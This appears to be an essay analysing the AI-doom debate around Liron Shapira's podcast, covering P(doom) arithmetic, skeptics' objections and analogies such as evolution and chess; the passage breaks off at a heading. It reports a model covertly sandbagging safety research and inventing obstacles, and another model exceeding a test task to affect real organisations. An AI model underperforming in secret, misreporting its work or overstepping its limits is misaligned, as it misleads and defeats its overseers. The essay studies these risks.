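Robins had already debated Shapira live in June 2025. He then went through the stops in an essay and arrived at 2.76 percent, in the middle of his earlier range of 1 to 5 percent. The debate had given him a way to organise his reasons but hadn't changed his conclusion.

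Before the podcast, he had read an Anthropic paper about AI agents that act against the people they work for. It had lowered his probability that AI would be aligned by default from 40 to 15 percent, a larger change than he made to any stop during the episode. This helped raise his first estimate to 38 percent. He then reduced it for three reasons: earlier predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) thought extinction very unlikely, and people inside AI companies and governments seemed calm. He multiplied 38 percent by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6, which gave about 3 percent.

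Shapira challenged all three reasons. He pointed out that even people in a world about to end would observe that humanity had survived so far. He cited a tweet about a respected forecasting group that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32 percent, and Robins said he would want to read the research. Shapira also read praise from former American security officials for a book by Yudkowsky's institute. Robins changed his multipliers to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, and his P(doom) rose to 8 percent.

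Some of this evidence was weak. Publishers print praise from people who liked a book, and former officials don't necessarily know what AI companies are doing now. Shapira himself said the quotes contained no secret information suggesting doom was more likely.

There was also a mistake in the calculation that neither of them noticed. Robins called his multipliers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds of an event, not its probability. A probability of 38 percent means odds of about 0.61 to 1. The correct calculation with his new multipliers is:

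0.61 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.137, or a probability of about 12 percent

Robins's original multipliers would have given about 5 percent, so his numbers implied a higher P(doom) than he reported, both before and after the debate. Shapira made a different mistake when he said that going from 3 to 8 percent was like going from 50 to over 90 percent. In terms of odds, it is like going from 50 to about 74 percent.

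At the end, Robins said his gut feeling was still about 5 percent. It had been 3 percent earlier in the episode. His calculation had also changed, but by a different amount. Nobody can tell from one recording whether either change lasted.

### Why guests rarely move

Shapira blames the way most people argue. He told Brodski that guests tend to make points and defend their egos, as in a school debate, without showing what would change their minds. Brodski thought few people change their minds during any conversation. Brodski's own change from religious belief to atheism took months. If he is right, an episode might influence a guest without any sign of it on the recording.

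The podcast may have helped change the economist Noah Smith's mind. In March 2026 Shapira announced that Smith, an earlier guest, had returned to explain why his P(doom) had risen tenfold. The rise came between the two episodes, so new AI systems or other people's arguments could also have influenced him.

Shapira has changed his mind about some things too. He used to think unemployment wasn't a serious problem. After David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, came on the show, Shapira began to worry that people could gradually lose economic power even without a sudden rise in AI's abilities. In March 2026, Doom Debates released a 2023 debate between Shapira and Quintin Pope, the alignment researcher who had criticised Yudkowsky's Bankless interview. Shapira wrote in the introduction that he had been forced to update his position because of Pope's knowledge of machine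 learning. He still puts P(doom) at about 50 percent.

Brodski thought that public debates about religion had changed the audience more than the participants, and the same could be true here. But Shapira's evidence about his viewers is mainly watch time, donations and praise, all of which could come from people who already feared AI.

### A host who takes a side

Shapira chooses the guests, prepares the questions and often comments on the debate afterwards. He also has a stake in the result. He isn't paid, but he has spent years arguing for one conclusion, and donors fund the show because they share his concern. He would probably have trouble paying his producer if he decided the danger was small.

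Shapira's commentary on his debate with Hanson shows how much control this gives him. Shapira thought his live arguments were about 60 percent as good as they could have been with unlimited time. He spent five hours reviewing the debate, selected the 30 percent he considered most important and added better replies, which Hanson had no chance to answer in the same piece. Readers can compare the commentary with the full recording, but anyone who reads only the commentary sees Shapira's improved replies alongside what Hanson said live.

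Shapira doesn't claim to be neutral. He compares himself to a "camper", a player in a shooting game who waits in one place and picks off whoever comes past. He told Robins that when a professor such as Duvenaud agrees with him on air, he gets "borrowed credibility", because the argument comes from the professor and Shapira is only the host.

Shapira defends the show partly by pointing to other podcasts, where he thinks skeptics can make bad arguments without anyone objecting. He also says he can't answer a guest until he understands their position, and that more than half of what he says in a debate is an attempt to state that position for them. Viewers have told him he gets the best out of people who normally frustrate them. Some thought he had questioned Hanson too gently, and Hanson pointed out at the end that Shapira could have said more about his own position.

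This is a reasonable defence of how Shapira treats his guests, but it does less to show that they represent the strongest opposition. He has invited Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither replied. Only about 10 percent of the people he invites accept, so the guests partly select themselves. But he also told Robins that skeptics' reasons "don't even line up", and treated this as a weakness in their case. Hanson expects AGI to take a long time and Israetel expects a superintelligence to spare people, but only one of them has to be right for humanity to survive.

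## Which other objections do skeptics keep raising, and how well do the replies hold?

Robins considered eleven stops on the Doom Train, but Shapira told a guest in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives* that he had identified eighty. He sorted them into doubts that AIs could take over and doubts that they would choose to. Most of the recurring objections in the recordings fit one of these groups, but some skeptics complain instead that nobody could check the argument for doom.

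### Will progress stall, or wait for slow experiments?

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, discussed AI regulation with host Nathan Labenz in the 2024 Cognitive Revolution episode *AI Safety Regulations*. According to Doom Debates' *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities* (2026), Casado treated AI as little more than a buzzword for statistical models and simulations, and therefore predicted incremental progress that would not threaten humanity. This summary comes from an opponent, Shapira, who recorded a long rebuttal in 2024 and rereleased it in May 2026 because he thought his own claims were aging well.

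In *Okay, Doomer* (2023), from the computer maker Oxide, co-founder Bryan Cantrill and his colleague Adam Leventhal argued that the hardware and systems doomers imagine are extremely hard to get right. They wanted to see AIs help engineers before anyone worried about engineers becoming obsolete. They discussed press-fit memory sockets, which manufacturers push into a circuit board without solder. If one pin makes poor contact, somebody has to test the board to find it, because reasoning alone can't identify the pin.

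Simple arithmetic shows why this could matter. Suppose that physical tests take up a fifth of the time needed to develop a new machine, and thinking takes up the rest. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people would finish the project only about five times sooner:

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 5

Proponents usually reply that a superintelligence would learn more from each test and run many tests at once. Lumpenspace challenged this reply in his debate with Shapira, objecting to Yudkowsky's scenario of microscopic machines that kill everyone in the same second. He argued that the machines would need instructions and enough energy to travel kilometres. He thought the usable radio spectrum was far too small to control a billion of them separately.

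Shapira answered that an AI able to build such machines could also coordinate them, perhaps by giving them some independence, like units in an army. But he admitted that getting them to act in the same second was "a little tricky" and suggested the same week instead. Lumpenspace accepted that the radio spectrum wouldn't save humanity and argued only that some limits on moving data and matter apply however clever the planner is. He was right about that, and Shapira offered no estimate to counter his.

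Shapira then said an AI wouldn't need microscopic machines, because it could take control with the internet and the technology of 2026. Slow experiments offer much less protection against an AI that relies on persuasion, money and existing machines.

Measurements since 2025 count heavily against a general stall. The nonprofit METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to almost seven working weeks. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a slower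 doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023.

These numbers are less precise than they look. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. The November figure is close to her original guess, although the new tasks make the comparison rough.

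In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a deeper problem, which is that no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same increase, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. A model that handles tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable. A skeptic can therefore accept all of METR's results and still doubt that intelligence itself is growing exponentially.

The skeptics' best evidence comes from the same tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train a model on problems that a computer can mark, such as coding and mathematics. It is harder to train one to choose a promising research direction,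 because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

Poor judgment has not yet stopped AI from speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study of this that METR carried out at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR estimated that AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Mowshowitz thinks such progress would probably end badly, but these findings are METR's.

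Casado's forecast of incremental progress has held up badly, at least for software. He said on The a16z Show that coding is "pretty much dead", though he added that engineering is not. Cantrill's objection has held up better. Engineers now get a lot of help from AI, but METR's tests consist largely of software tasks, so they provide little evidence of how fast an AI could develop a new physical technology.

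### Do corporations show that people can live with superintelligence?

Moshe Vardi, one of Shapira's guests, is a computer scientist at Rice University who has worked on automated reasoning for almost fifty years. When he first read about the AI that turns everything into paperclips, he wanted to tell Nick Bostrom to open his eyes. Vardi thinks large corporations are already superintelligent, because they combine many people's intelligence to do what no individual could, and that they maximise profit instead of paperclips. Hotz had made a similar comparison with his chicken farm example.

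Vardi does not find the comparison reassuring, even though people have lived with powerful corporations and states for centuries. He said that nobody had found a way to restrain these companies, and he worries about a few very rich people using risky technology to become richer. He put the chance of human extinction by 2050 below 1 percent, but gave a 50 percent chance that people would be "screwed", mainly by mass unemployment and its political effects.

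Shapira told him that this was a reasonable worry but didn't answer the question. Yudkowsky had given Hotz a fuller answer, saying that people are very bad at combining their brainpower. A company with 100,000 employees can do many things at once, but every idea it uses has to fit inside somebody's head, and its managers can't read faster than other people.

A corporation also depends on people who need the same air and food as everyone else. Its employees can refuse an order, resign or call a reporter. This is probably a large part of why companies rarely do anything that would kill their own workforce. A superintelligence not made up of people would lack this safeguard, so the record of corporations is weak evidence of how it would behave.

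Vardi's stronger point is that people will decide what the machines do. He said during the interview that he was revising his beliefs, having always pictured doom as an AI deciding to destroy humanity. He now thought it more plausible that people would start a disaster and AI would be the means. His example was a crisis between China and the United States in which AI controls the nuclear forces.

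Shapira asked Vardi whether a network of data centres as capable as a hundred million geniuses could kill all humans if a hacker broke in and ordered it to. Vardi kept answering that people wouldn't build such a system without protections. He pointed out that launching a nuclear missile requires two people, and that treaties have helped to prevent nuclear war so far. Shapira wanted him to consider what the system could do separately from the chance that anyone would build it. Vardi was entitled to resist, because a low chance at either step is enough for a low P(doom). But the protections he was counting on would have to come from companies that he thinks society doesn't control.

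Events in 2026 gave him some support. Anthropic let METR examine a great deal of private information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still can't check much of the evidence about one of the most important questions in AI, because a company owns it.

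The same study makes the comparison less reassuring, because as AI does more of a company's research, the company depends less on employees who could object. Vardi's corporations and Shapira's superintelligence would then be harder to tell apart.

### Have today's models already absorbed human values?

In 2023, Quintin Pope and Shapira debated whether developers had already solved alignment. According to Shapira in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Pope said it had been "basically solved" by training models to imitate people and by RLHF, in which people rate the answers.

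Pope expected alignment methods to keep improving along with AI's abilities. He didn't mean that the methods of 2023 would work unchanged on a superintelligence. He compared alignment to car suspension. A suspension from the 1960s would do badly in a modern high-performance car, but nobody doubts that engineers can build suspensions for future cars.

Shapira replied that human ratings work only while people can judge the answers. Anyone can recognise praise for Hitler. But if a much smarter AI asks whether to put a DNA sequence into an organism, a person may approve it because it looks harmless, and everyone may be dead two days later.

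Pope doubted that such an AI would arise. He thought a model becomes good at something only if its training data distinguish good performance from bad in a way that people can at least partly understand. To write moving poetry, for example, it needs poems that somebody has marked as moving, or an experiment that shows which poems make readers cry. He thought Shapira was imagining abilities far beyond what any data could teach.

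Pope also asked whether their disagreement affected P(doom) much. Even if AIs could reason far beyond their data, he said, the data would still determine what they used that reasoning for. He added that an AI that generalised better might also learn more from human feedback about how to behave. Shapira answered that one malicious person could modify an open-source model and push it towards a dangerous design. Pope doubted that such a design would be more capable than the ordinary kind, but his argument about training data doesn't cover someone who chooses the data to do harm.

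Pope's forecast has held up well. He expected that within five years AI would know every useful software library and write code in any language as well as the best programmer, quickly and cheaply, but he didn't expect it to be able to clone a strawberry.

Mathematics is a harder case for him, because AI has solved famous problems whose answers were not in any textbook. He could reply that a computer can check a proof, so training still had a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. But a model learns nothing about human values from having its proofs checked. It can therefore become better than people at mathematics while its values still depend on human ratings, which is the gap that worried Shapira.

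*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, complicates Pope's case. It reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10 percent when it was safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI could not find the exact cause.

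This shows that a leading model can secretly work against its users' purposes and that its developer's monitors can mostly miss it, but not that the model wanted power or wished anyone harm. The drop went along with ethical doubts about the work, and some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of the tasks openly. So the model may well have absorbed human values in some form, but nobody intended it to act on them by pretending to try.

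Anthropic's models provide a second test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and widespread misalignment that its researchers have missed. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

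Their review found that the evidence for safety was weak, not that a model was misaligned. The reviewers, who work with METR, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication but removed nothing. Its own report lists further limits, including that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe.

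More direct evidence of bad behaviour comes from a test in which the UK's AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated computer network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking, so the 21 percent rate does not estimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. But an AI with a firm grasp of what people wanted would have stayed inside the simulation.

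Some specialists have nevertheless moved towards Pope's view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his probability of extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. The article argues, however, that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Pope was right that training on human text and ratings could produce models that behave well most of the time. But the evidence doesn't show that the problem is basically solved, because developers can't yet tell reliably when a model is only appearing to cooperate.

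### Would a very clever mind see what is right, or get bored?

Pope expected AI to get good goals from training, whereas Lumpenspace expects it to get them from intelligence. He told Shapira that animals begin to examine their own goals around the level of crows or primates, so he considered a paperclip maximiser an implausible mix of godlike means and "insect-like ends".

Shapira asked whether this meant that intelligence tends towards morality. Lumpenspace said no several times, but about two minutes later he said that morality and intelligence go together. The two answers are consistent if he meant a morality that people wouldn't recognise, but then his objection offers little reassurance that humans would survive.

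Shapira brought up the physicist David Deutsch, whose ideas supply a stronger version of the objection. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can in principle understand anything anyone can explain. A mind like that can criticise any idea, including the idea that its goal is worth pursuing. So an AI that could never question the value of paperclips wouldn't be fully general. Lumpenspace didn't use this argument. He thought it would be an incredible coincidence if such an important threshold lay exactly at the human level.

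Proponents reply that a mind needs some standard for judging its goals. Shapira imagined a man whose only goal was to buy the most expensive mansion in the world. If he could improve himself, he would become a better businessman than Jeff Bezos but still want the mansion. Likewise, an AI that wanted paperclips would judge a proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result, and reject it. It could understand every argument against paperclips and have no reason to act on them.

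Lumpenspace's best answer was that goals and means don't stay separate, because nature has always turned means into ends. Curiosity may have helped people's ancestors find food, but people now enjoy learning things that will never feed them. Training could affect an AI in the same way, because it rewards behaviour without recording what the behaviour is for. This is a serious problem for Shapira's picture of an agent with one fixed goal. But it doesn't make the AI safe, because an AI that began by acquiring resources as a means and came to want them for their own sake would be just as dangerous.

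The evidence from 2026 is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's ethical doubts affected its work in a way that OpenAI hadn't seen in the less advanced GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though a follower of Lumpenspace could take the difference as a sign that smarter models form more independent judgments. METR's tests suggest that technical skill doesn't automatically bring insight, since models that finish long programming tasks are still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

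### Would AI keep people for study or trade?

An AI might spare people without sharing any of their values if they were useful to it. But curiosity, the motive Mike Israetel proposes, might lead it to spare only a small fraction of them. To estimate how common a trait is, an AI could study a random sample of a million people, with a standard error of at most 0.05 percentage points. Studying all eight billion would make the estimate only slightly more precise.

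Israetel could answer that averages are the least interesting thing about people. A sample of a million would probably miss a talent that appears once in a billion births, and a few thousand people cannot represent a civilisation. A curious AI would therefore have a good reason to preserve whole societies.

In 2024 the economist Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep good jobs even if AI were better at everything. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade when they differ in what each has to give up to produce something.

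Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or carry out 100 inspections, while a person can produce a tenth of a design or carry out one inspection. The AI gives up one design for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. If the AI gives the person half a design per inspection, both gain. The person gets five times as much as they would by designing, and the AI gives up half as much as it would by doing the inspections itself.

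But the theory assumes that the AI can't take what the person owns. If the land and energy that support one person could instead run a machine that does two inspections an hour, the AI would gain more by taking them. Smith recognised a milder form of this danger, in which AI outbids people for energy, and suggested that governments could reserve some energy for people.

Yudkowsky replied to such hopes the same year in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by leaving it alone. Yudkowsky argued that it still wouldn't do so without a reason, just as a billionaire doesn't hand out small sums to everyone who asks. But because the sacrifice is so small, even a very weak preference for human survival might be enough. Yudkowsky therefore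 has to argue that training won't produce even a weak preference, which returns the dispute to Pope's question.

Law may be a better protection than usefulness. Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should worry less about whether robots share their values and more about whether robots share their laws. AIs that own property would want secure property rights too, and an AI that robbed people might alarm the other AIs. This protection fails if the AIs can easily agree on a rule that protects AIs but not people, and Yudkowsky expects them to do so.

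At present people can clearly offer work that AI models can't do. METR's staff could judge which evaluations were useful, while the models couldn't design a useful one. That advantage may not last, and no experiment so far can show what a superintelligence would do with people it didn't need.

### Can anyone test the claim before it is too late?

In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu published the essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, so they have a financial interest in the subject. They criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, for relying on parables and theory where it needed evidence. They also said its argument led to no predictions that people could check before the catastrophe. Patel had said something similar when he compared Yudkowsky's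 reasoning to a witch trial.

Probability theory makes the complaint more precise. Suppose someone thinks doom has a 50 percent chance, and expects tests to catch a model misbehaving with 80 percent probability if doom is coming and 40 percent if it isn't. Catching one should raise her P(doom) to 67 percent, and finding nothing should lower it to 25 percent. If she thinks good behaviour is equally likely either way, then bad behaviour can't be evidence for doom either. A proponent who treats every misbehaving model as evidence for doom must therefore treat good behaviour as at least some evidence against it. Yudkowsky explained this rule himself in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007).

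Vardi told Shapira that people get their estimates of extinction risk "out of thin air". He then said that he would drive from Houston to Austin if the risk of dying was one in a million, but not if it was 1 percent, and he put the risk of extinction below 1 percent. The two risks in his example differ by a factor of 10,000, and no one can measure where between them the risk of extinction falls.

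Proponents can reply that the skeptics' prediction that a superintelligence will be safe is no easier to test. Nobody can check it without building one, and a failed test might cause extinction. Scientists study the effects of nuclear war without starting one, by testing parts of the theory such as how soot spreads through the atmosphere. Researchers can also test parts of the argument for doom, including whether AI speeds up AI research and whether models hide what they are doing.

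Companies can make such tests more useful by deciding in advance what result would worry them. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A threshold is a weaker test if the company can change it, and Anthropic's August report included a change to its threshold for automated research.

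GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance supports the proponents' claim that good behaviour can be a pretence. It also helps the skeptics, because researchers exposed it by changing the stated purpose of a task and comparing the results, which shows that a model's deception can leave evidence. Finding no difference in a much more capable model would be less reassuring, because that model might have detected the test.

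Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make the stronger case against anyone who is nearly certain of doom, because near certainty requires strong evidence for every step and nobody has yet been able to observe the last steps. Their objection is weaker against Shapira, who gives doom a 50% chance and has said what would lower his estimate. Proponents and skeptics would still have to agree on a test for how hard alignment is.

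| Objection | Usual reply | State of the evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress will stall or wait for experiments | AI speeds up research and needs no new physical technology to take over | Strongly against a stall in software; physical limits remain largely untested |
| Corporations are already superintelligent | Corporations depend on people and think at human speed | Supports Vardi's worry about weak oversight, but gives little reason for comfort |
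| Models have absorbed human values | Good behaviour may not last once people can't judge the answers | Mixed: models mostly behave well, but one leading model secretly did worse work |
| A clever mind would reject bad or boring goals | Understanding an argument doesn't make a mind care about it | Thin: goals can change, but not reliably for the better |
| AI would keep people for study or trade | It could gain more by taking their resources | No direct test; the cost of sparing Earth would be very low |
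| Nobody can test the claim | Researchers can test parts of it, and safety is just as hard to prove | Several steps are now measurable; the final ones are not, which counts against near certainty |

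## How much do the proponents' analogies prove?

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so proponents explain what they expect by comparing it with something familiar. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a forum post, illustrates the logic of such arguments with cigarettes. Governments regulate cigarettes, which can do more harm than good. AI might also do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it too. The conclusion follows only if AI and cigarettes are alike in the ways that matter for regulation.

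How alike the two cases in an analogy have to be depends on what the speaker wants to establish. One case is enough to show that something is possible. In 1972 a flight attendant survived a fall of ten kilometres without a parachute, which proves that people can survive such a fall, but not that they are likely to. To explain how something works, the familiar case needs to share the relevant mechanism. To show that something is likely, the speaker needs typical cases, preferably many.

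### Evolution and ice cream

Yudkowsky relies on evolution more than on any other comparison. On Bankless, he described natural selection as a search that kept whatever helped organisms pass on their genes. Over millions of generations it produced intelligent humans, who only recently learned that genes exist. They liked sugar, fat and salt because ancestors who sought out honey and gazelle meat left more descendants. Then they invented ice cream, which suits those tastes better than anything their ancestors could find. They also invented contraception. If people wanted what selection had favoured, he said, they would find condoms revolting and men would compete to donate to sperm banks.

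The inference to AI goes like this:

1. Selection and AI training both make many small changes and keep those that improve a score.
2. Selection produced minds that want things which used to go along with a good score, such as sweet food and sex, and not the score itself.
3. This mattered little until humans became clever enough to change their surroundings.
4. Training could therefore produce an AI that behaves well at first and wants something else, which becomes obvious only when the AI has new options.

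Yudkowsky's strictest version of the claim was that no law of nature guarantees that a mind will want what its makers optimised for. A single counterexample establishes that, and humans are one. He offered only a "wild guess" about what an AI would want instead. He suggested that a model trained to predict people might come to like tiny imitation people that were easier to predict, much as humans came to like ice cream.

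Patel disputed the second step. He thought humans had not strayed very far, because billions of people exist and most still want children. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine an offer to replace a child's DNA with another material that would make the child healthier and a bit smarter. Patel said he would accept but most people wouldn't. Yudkowsky added that anyone could already fill a gallon jar with their own DNA using PCR, a laboratory method for copying it, but nobody does. Patel preferred to judge by what people had done so far. Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would imply that 2024 would never arrive, because it never had before.

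The jar shows that people don't want copies of their genes for their own sake. Patel was right that the result has not been a disaster for the genes, since there are more copies of human genes than ever. But the trend is less favourable to him, because women had about five children on average in the 1960s and now have a little over two. The gap between what selection favoured and what people do has widened as they have gained more choice.

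### Pope's objection

Pope thinks the comparison provides no evidence about how likely AI is to go wrong, because selection and training act on different things. Selection changes genomes, which build brains that can learn and that find certain things rewarding. Those brains then acquire their values over a lifetime. Training changes the network itself, so it acts directly on whatever the AI has in place of values. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, his reply to the Bankless interview, Pope compared selection to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by choosing only the shape of the fuselage before take-off.

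He added that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour people who valued it. Text about human values, by contrast, appears throughout a language model's training.

Pope also rejected the idea that humans were trained on the savannah and then went out into the modern world. He argued that each person starts learning afresh. Someone who grows up with ice cream tastes it, finds it rewarding and wants more, while someone who grows up without it never develops that preference. Pope treated these as two separate training runs and concluded that developers should not reward an AI for doing bad things. He admitted that this isn't easy, because developers often use a reward system that is itself a trained network, and they don't know exactly what it rewards.

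A commenter found this passage incoherent, because a person who eats ice cream and finds it rewarding is exactly what we would expect from current methods. The commenter has a point, because people who rate a chatbot's answers can reward flattery without meaning to.

Proponents also use evolution to argue that AI's abilities could suddenly leap ahead while alignment methods stop working, which Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares calls a "sharp left turn". Human abilities made a similar leap, which *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) explains with rough arithmetic. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while the genome gets one. For most animals, nearly everything an individual learned died with it. Then humans began to pass knowledge on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation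 learned survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes did.

Pope argued that AI developers have no such reserve, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model and don't discard billions of small ones. He thought AI progress could still speed up sharply if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data. But he expected smaller jumps than culture had produced, and believed people could run experiments along the way.

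*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, written by a worried reader, asks what would happen if many copies of an AI could each do a human researcher's job at a computer's speed. It says that a rise to superintelligence within a few years would be sharp by anyone's standard. It also says that Pope's point about separate training runs is not reassuring, because if a mind's values depend heavily on the details of its training, developers take a new risk each time they train a more capable model with new data and methods.

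The reader's best argument was that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to spread their genes, Pope would surely count that as good news about AI. If so, what actually happened must be at least slightly bad news.

This is correct, but "slightly" could mean very little. Suppose someone gives even odds to the view that training usually fails to instil the intended goal. She thinks evolution had a 90 percent chance of failing if that view is right, and a 60 percent chance if it is wrong, because evolution is such a clumsy process. Learning that evolution failed should then raise her from 50 to 60 percent:

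(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The closer those two chances are, the less she learns, and Pope in effect argues that they are almost equal. But he goes too far in saying that nobody should mention evolution even as an illustration. Evolution proves that a search for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, and it helps explain how. As evidence of how often this happens in AI, though, it is a single case from a very different process. The game-playing AI that ran past its coin is more relevant evidence because it came from the kind of training under dispute. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is also more relevant. That speedup is far less than 100,000-fold, but it came about in the way Pope thought possible.

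### Chess, and what the board leaves out

Yudkowsky's point that we can predict that the chess engine Stockfish will win, but not which moves it will make, also applies to human champions. He told the Bankless hosts that anyone who could predict Garry Kasparov's exact moves would be at least as good at chess as Kasparov.

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hotz brought up Kasparov's 1999 internet game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Kasparov won after four months. Hotz thought the World would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky replied that no group of humans could beat Stockfish 15 however long they practised.

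They could both be right. The World played far better than most of its members could have alone, so people can combine their abilities, but only up to a limit, and an engine can exceed that limit.

The comparison with chess works well as an explanation of why "you can't say how it would beat us" is a weak objection. But proponents sometimes forget that it also implies that someone who can't predict the moves shouldn't put much weight on a particular sequence of them. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* criticizes the two men for spending a lot of time arguing about a superhuman agent's strategies after agreeing that humans can't predict them.

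Chess is much weaker as evidence that humans would lose. Both players start with equal forces, whereas people would start with nearly all the power stations, factories and armies. A grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time should beat Stockfish. An engine also has the complete rules and can test any sequence of moves before playing it, but nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or politics.

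Chess also has no dice. Suppose the stronger side in a contest involving chance has a 55 percent chance of winning each round. Its chance of winning most of 1,001 rounds is better than 99.9 percent. A long competition for money and influence would resemble the 1,001 rounds, so a small advantage in intelligence could be decisive. A secret attempt to seize power would be closer to a single round if people would switch the AI off after a failed attempt.

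Proponents can answer that the lack of rules would help the stronger side. Stockfish can't bribe its opponent or invent a new piece, while a superintelligence might find kinds of moves that people don't know exist. I expect this advantage to matter a great deal against an AI far beyond us and less against one only somewhat ahead.

The largest difference between chess and the AI case is that one chess player's win is by definition the other's loss. Proponents who use the chess analogy are therefore assuming a conflict between AI and people, which is what they have to show.

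### Ants and aliens

*Too Many Metaphors*, a LessWrong post by someone new to AI safety, describes the writer's attempt to explain the danger to their father. The writer began with misaligned goals and the limits of current methods. The father concluded that giving powerful tools to people with different values was risky but wouldn't end humanity. The writer then asked him to imagine building a highway with an anthill in the way, where the builders don't hate the ants but simply don't care about them. This helped because the father had been picturing human villains, and he now saw that the danger didn't require any.

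The ant analogy serves that purpose very well, but it is less useful for predicting extinction. People have built millions of kilometres of road, and ants still outnumber them by more than a million to one, because builders destroy only the anthills that are in their way. To predict extinction, a proponent has to argue that an AI would want nearly all the land, or would change the climate or the atmosphere so much that people couldn't survive anywhere. People also choose how to train an AI, whereas ants had no part in making humans.

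Comparisons with aliens have a similar weakness. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that building superior machines was a bit like inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves forever. When Hotz told Yudkowsky that humanity had survived worse than Covid and would be fine, Yudkowsky asked whether it had ever fought off waves of alien invaders. Hotz called that unfair. Yudkowsky's question was reasonable, since surviving viruses is little evidence that we could survive an intelligent opponent. But aliens would arrive with their goals already formed, so the comparison leaves out the possibility, which Pope and Patel argued for, that training on human writing makes AI less alien.

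In his debate with Wolfram, Yudkowsky used the historical example of European settlers in America. They wanted gold and land, and many Native Americans died because they were in the way. The example shows that a group with better technology can ruin another without setting out to exterminate it, but not that the weaker group dies out, since millions of Native Americans are alive today. A proponent could reply that the settlers had human needs and some human sympathy, and that an AI might have neither.

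### Planets, suns and lottery tickets

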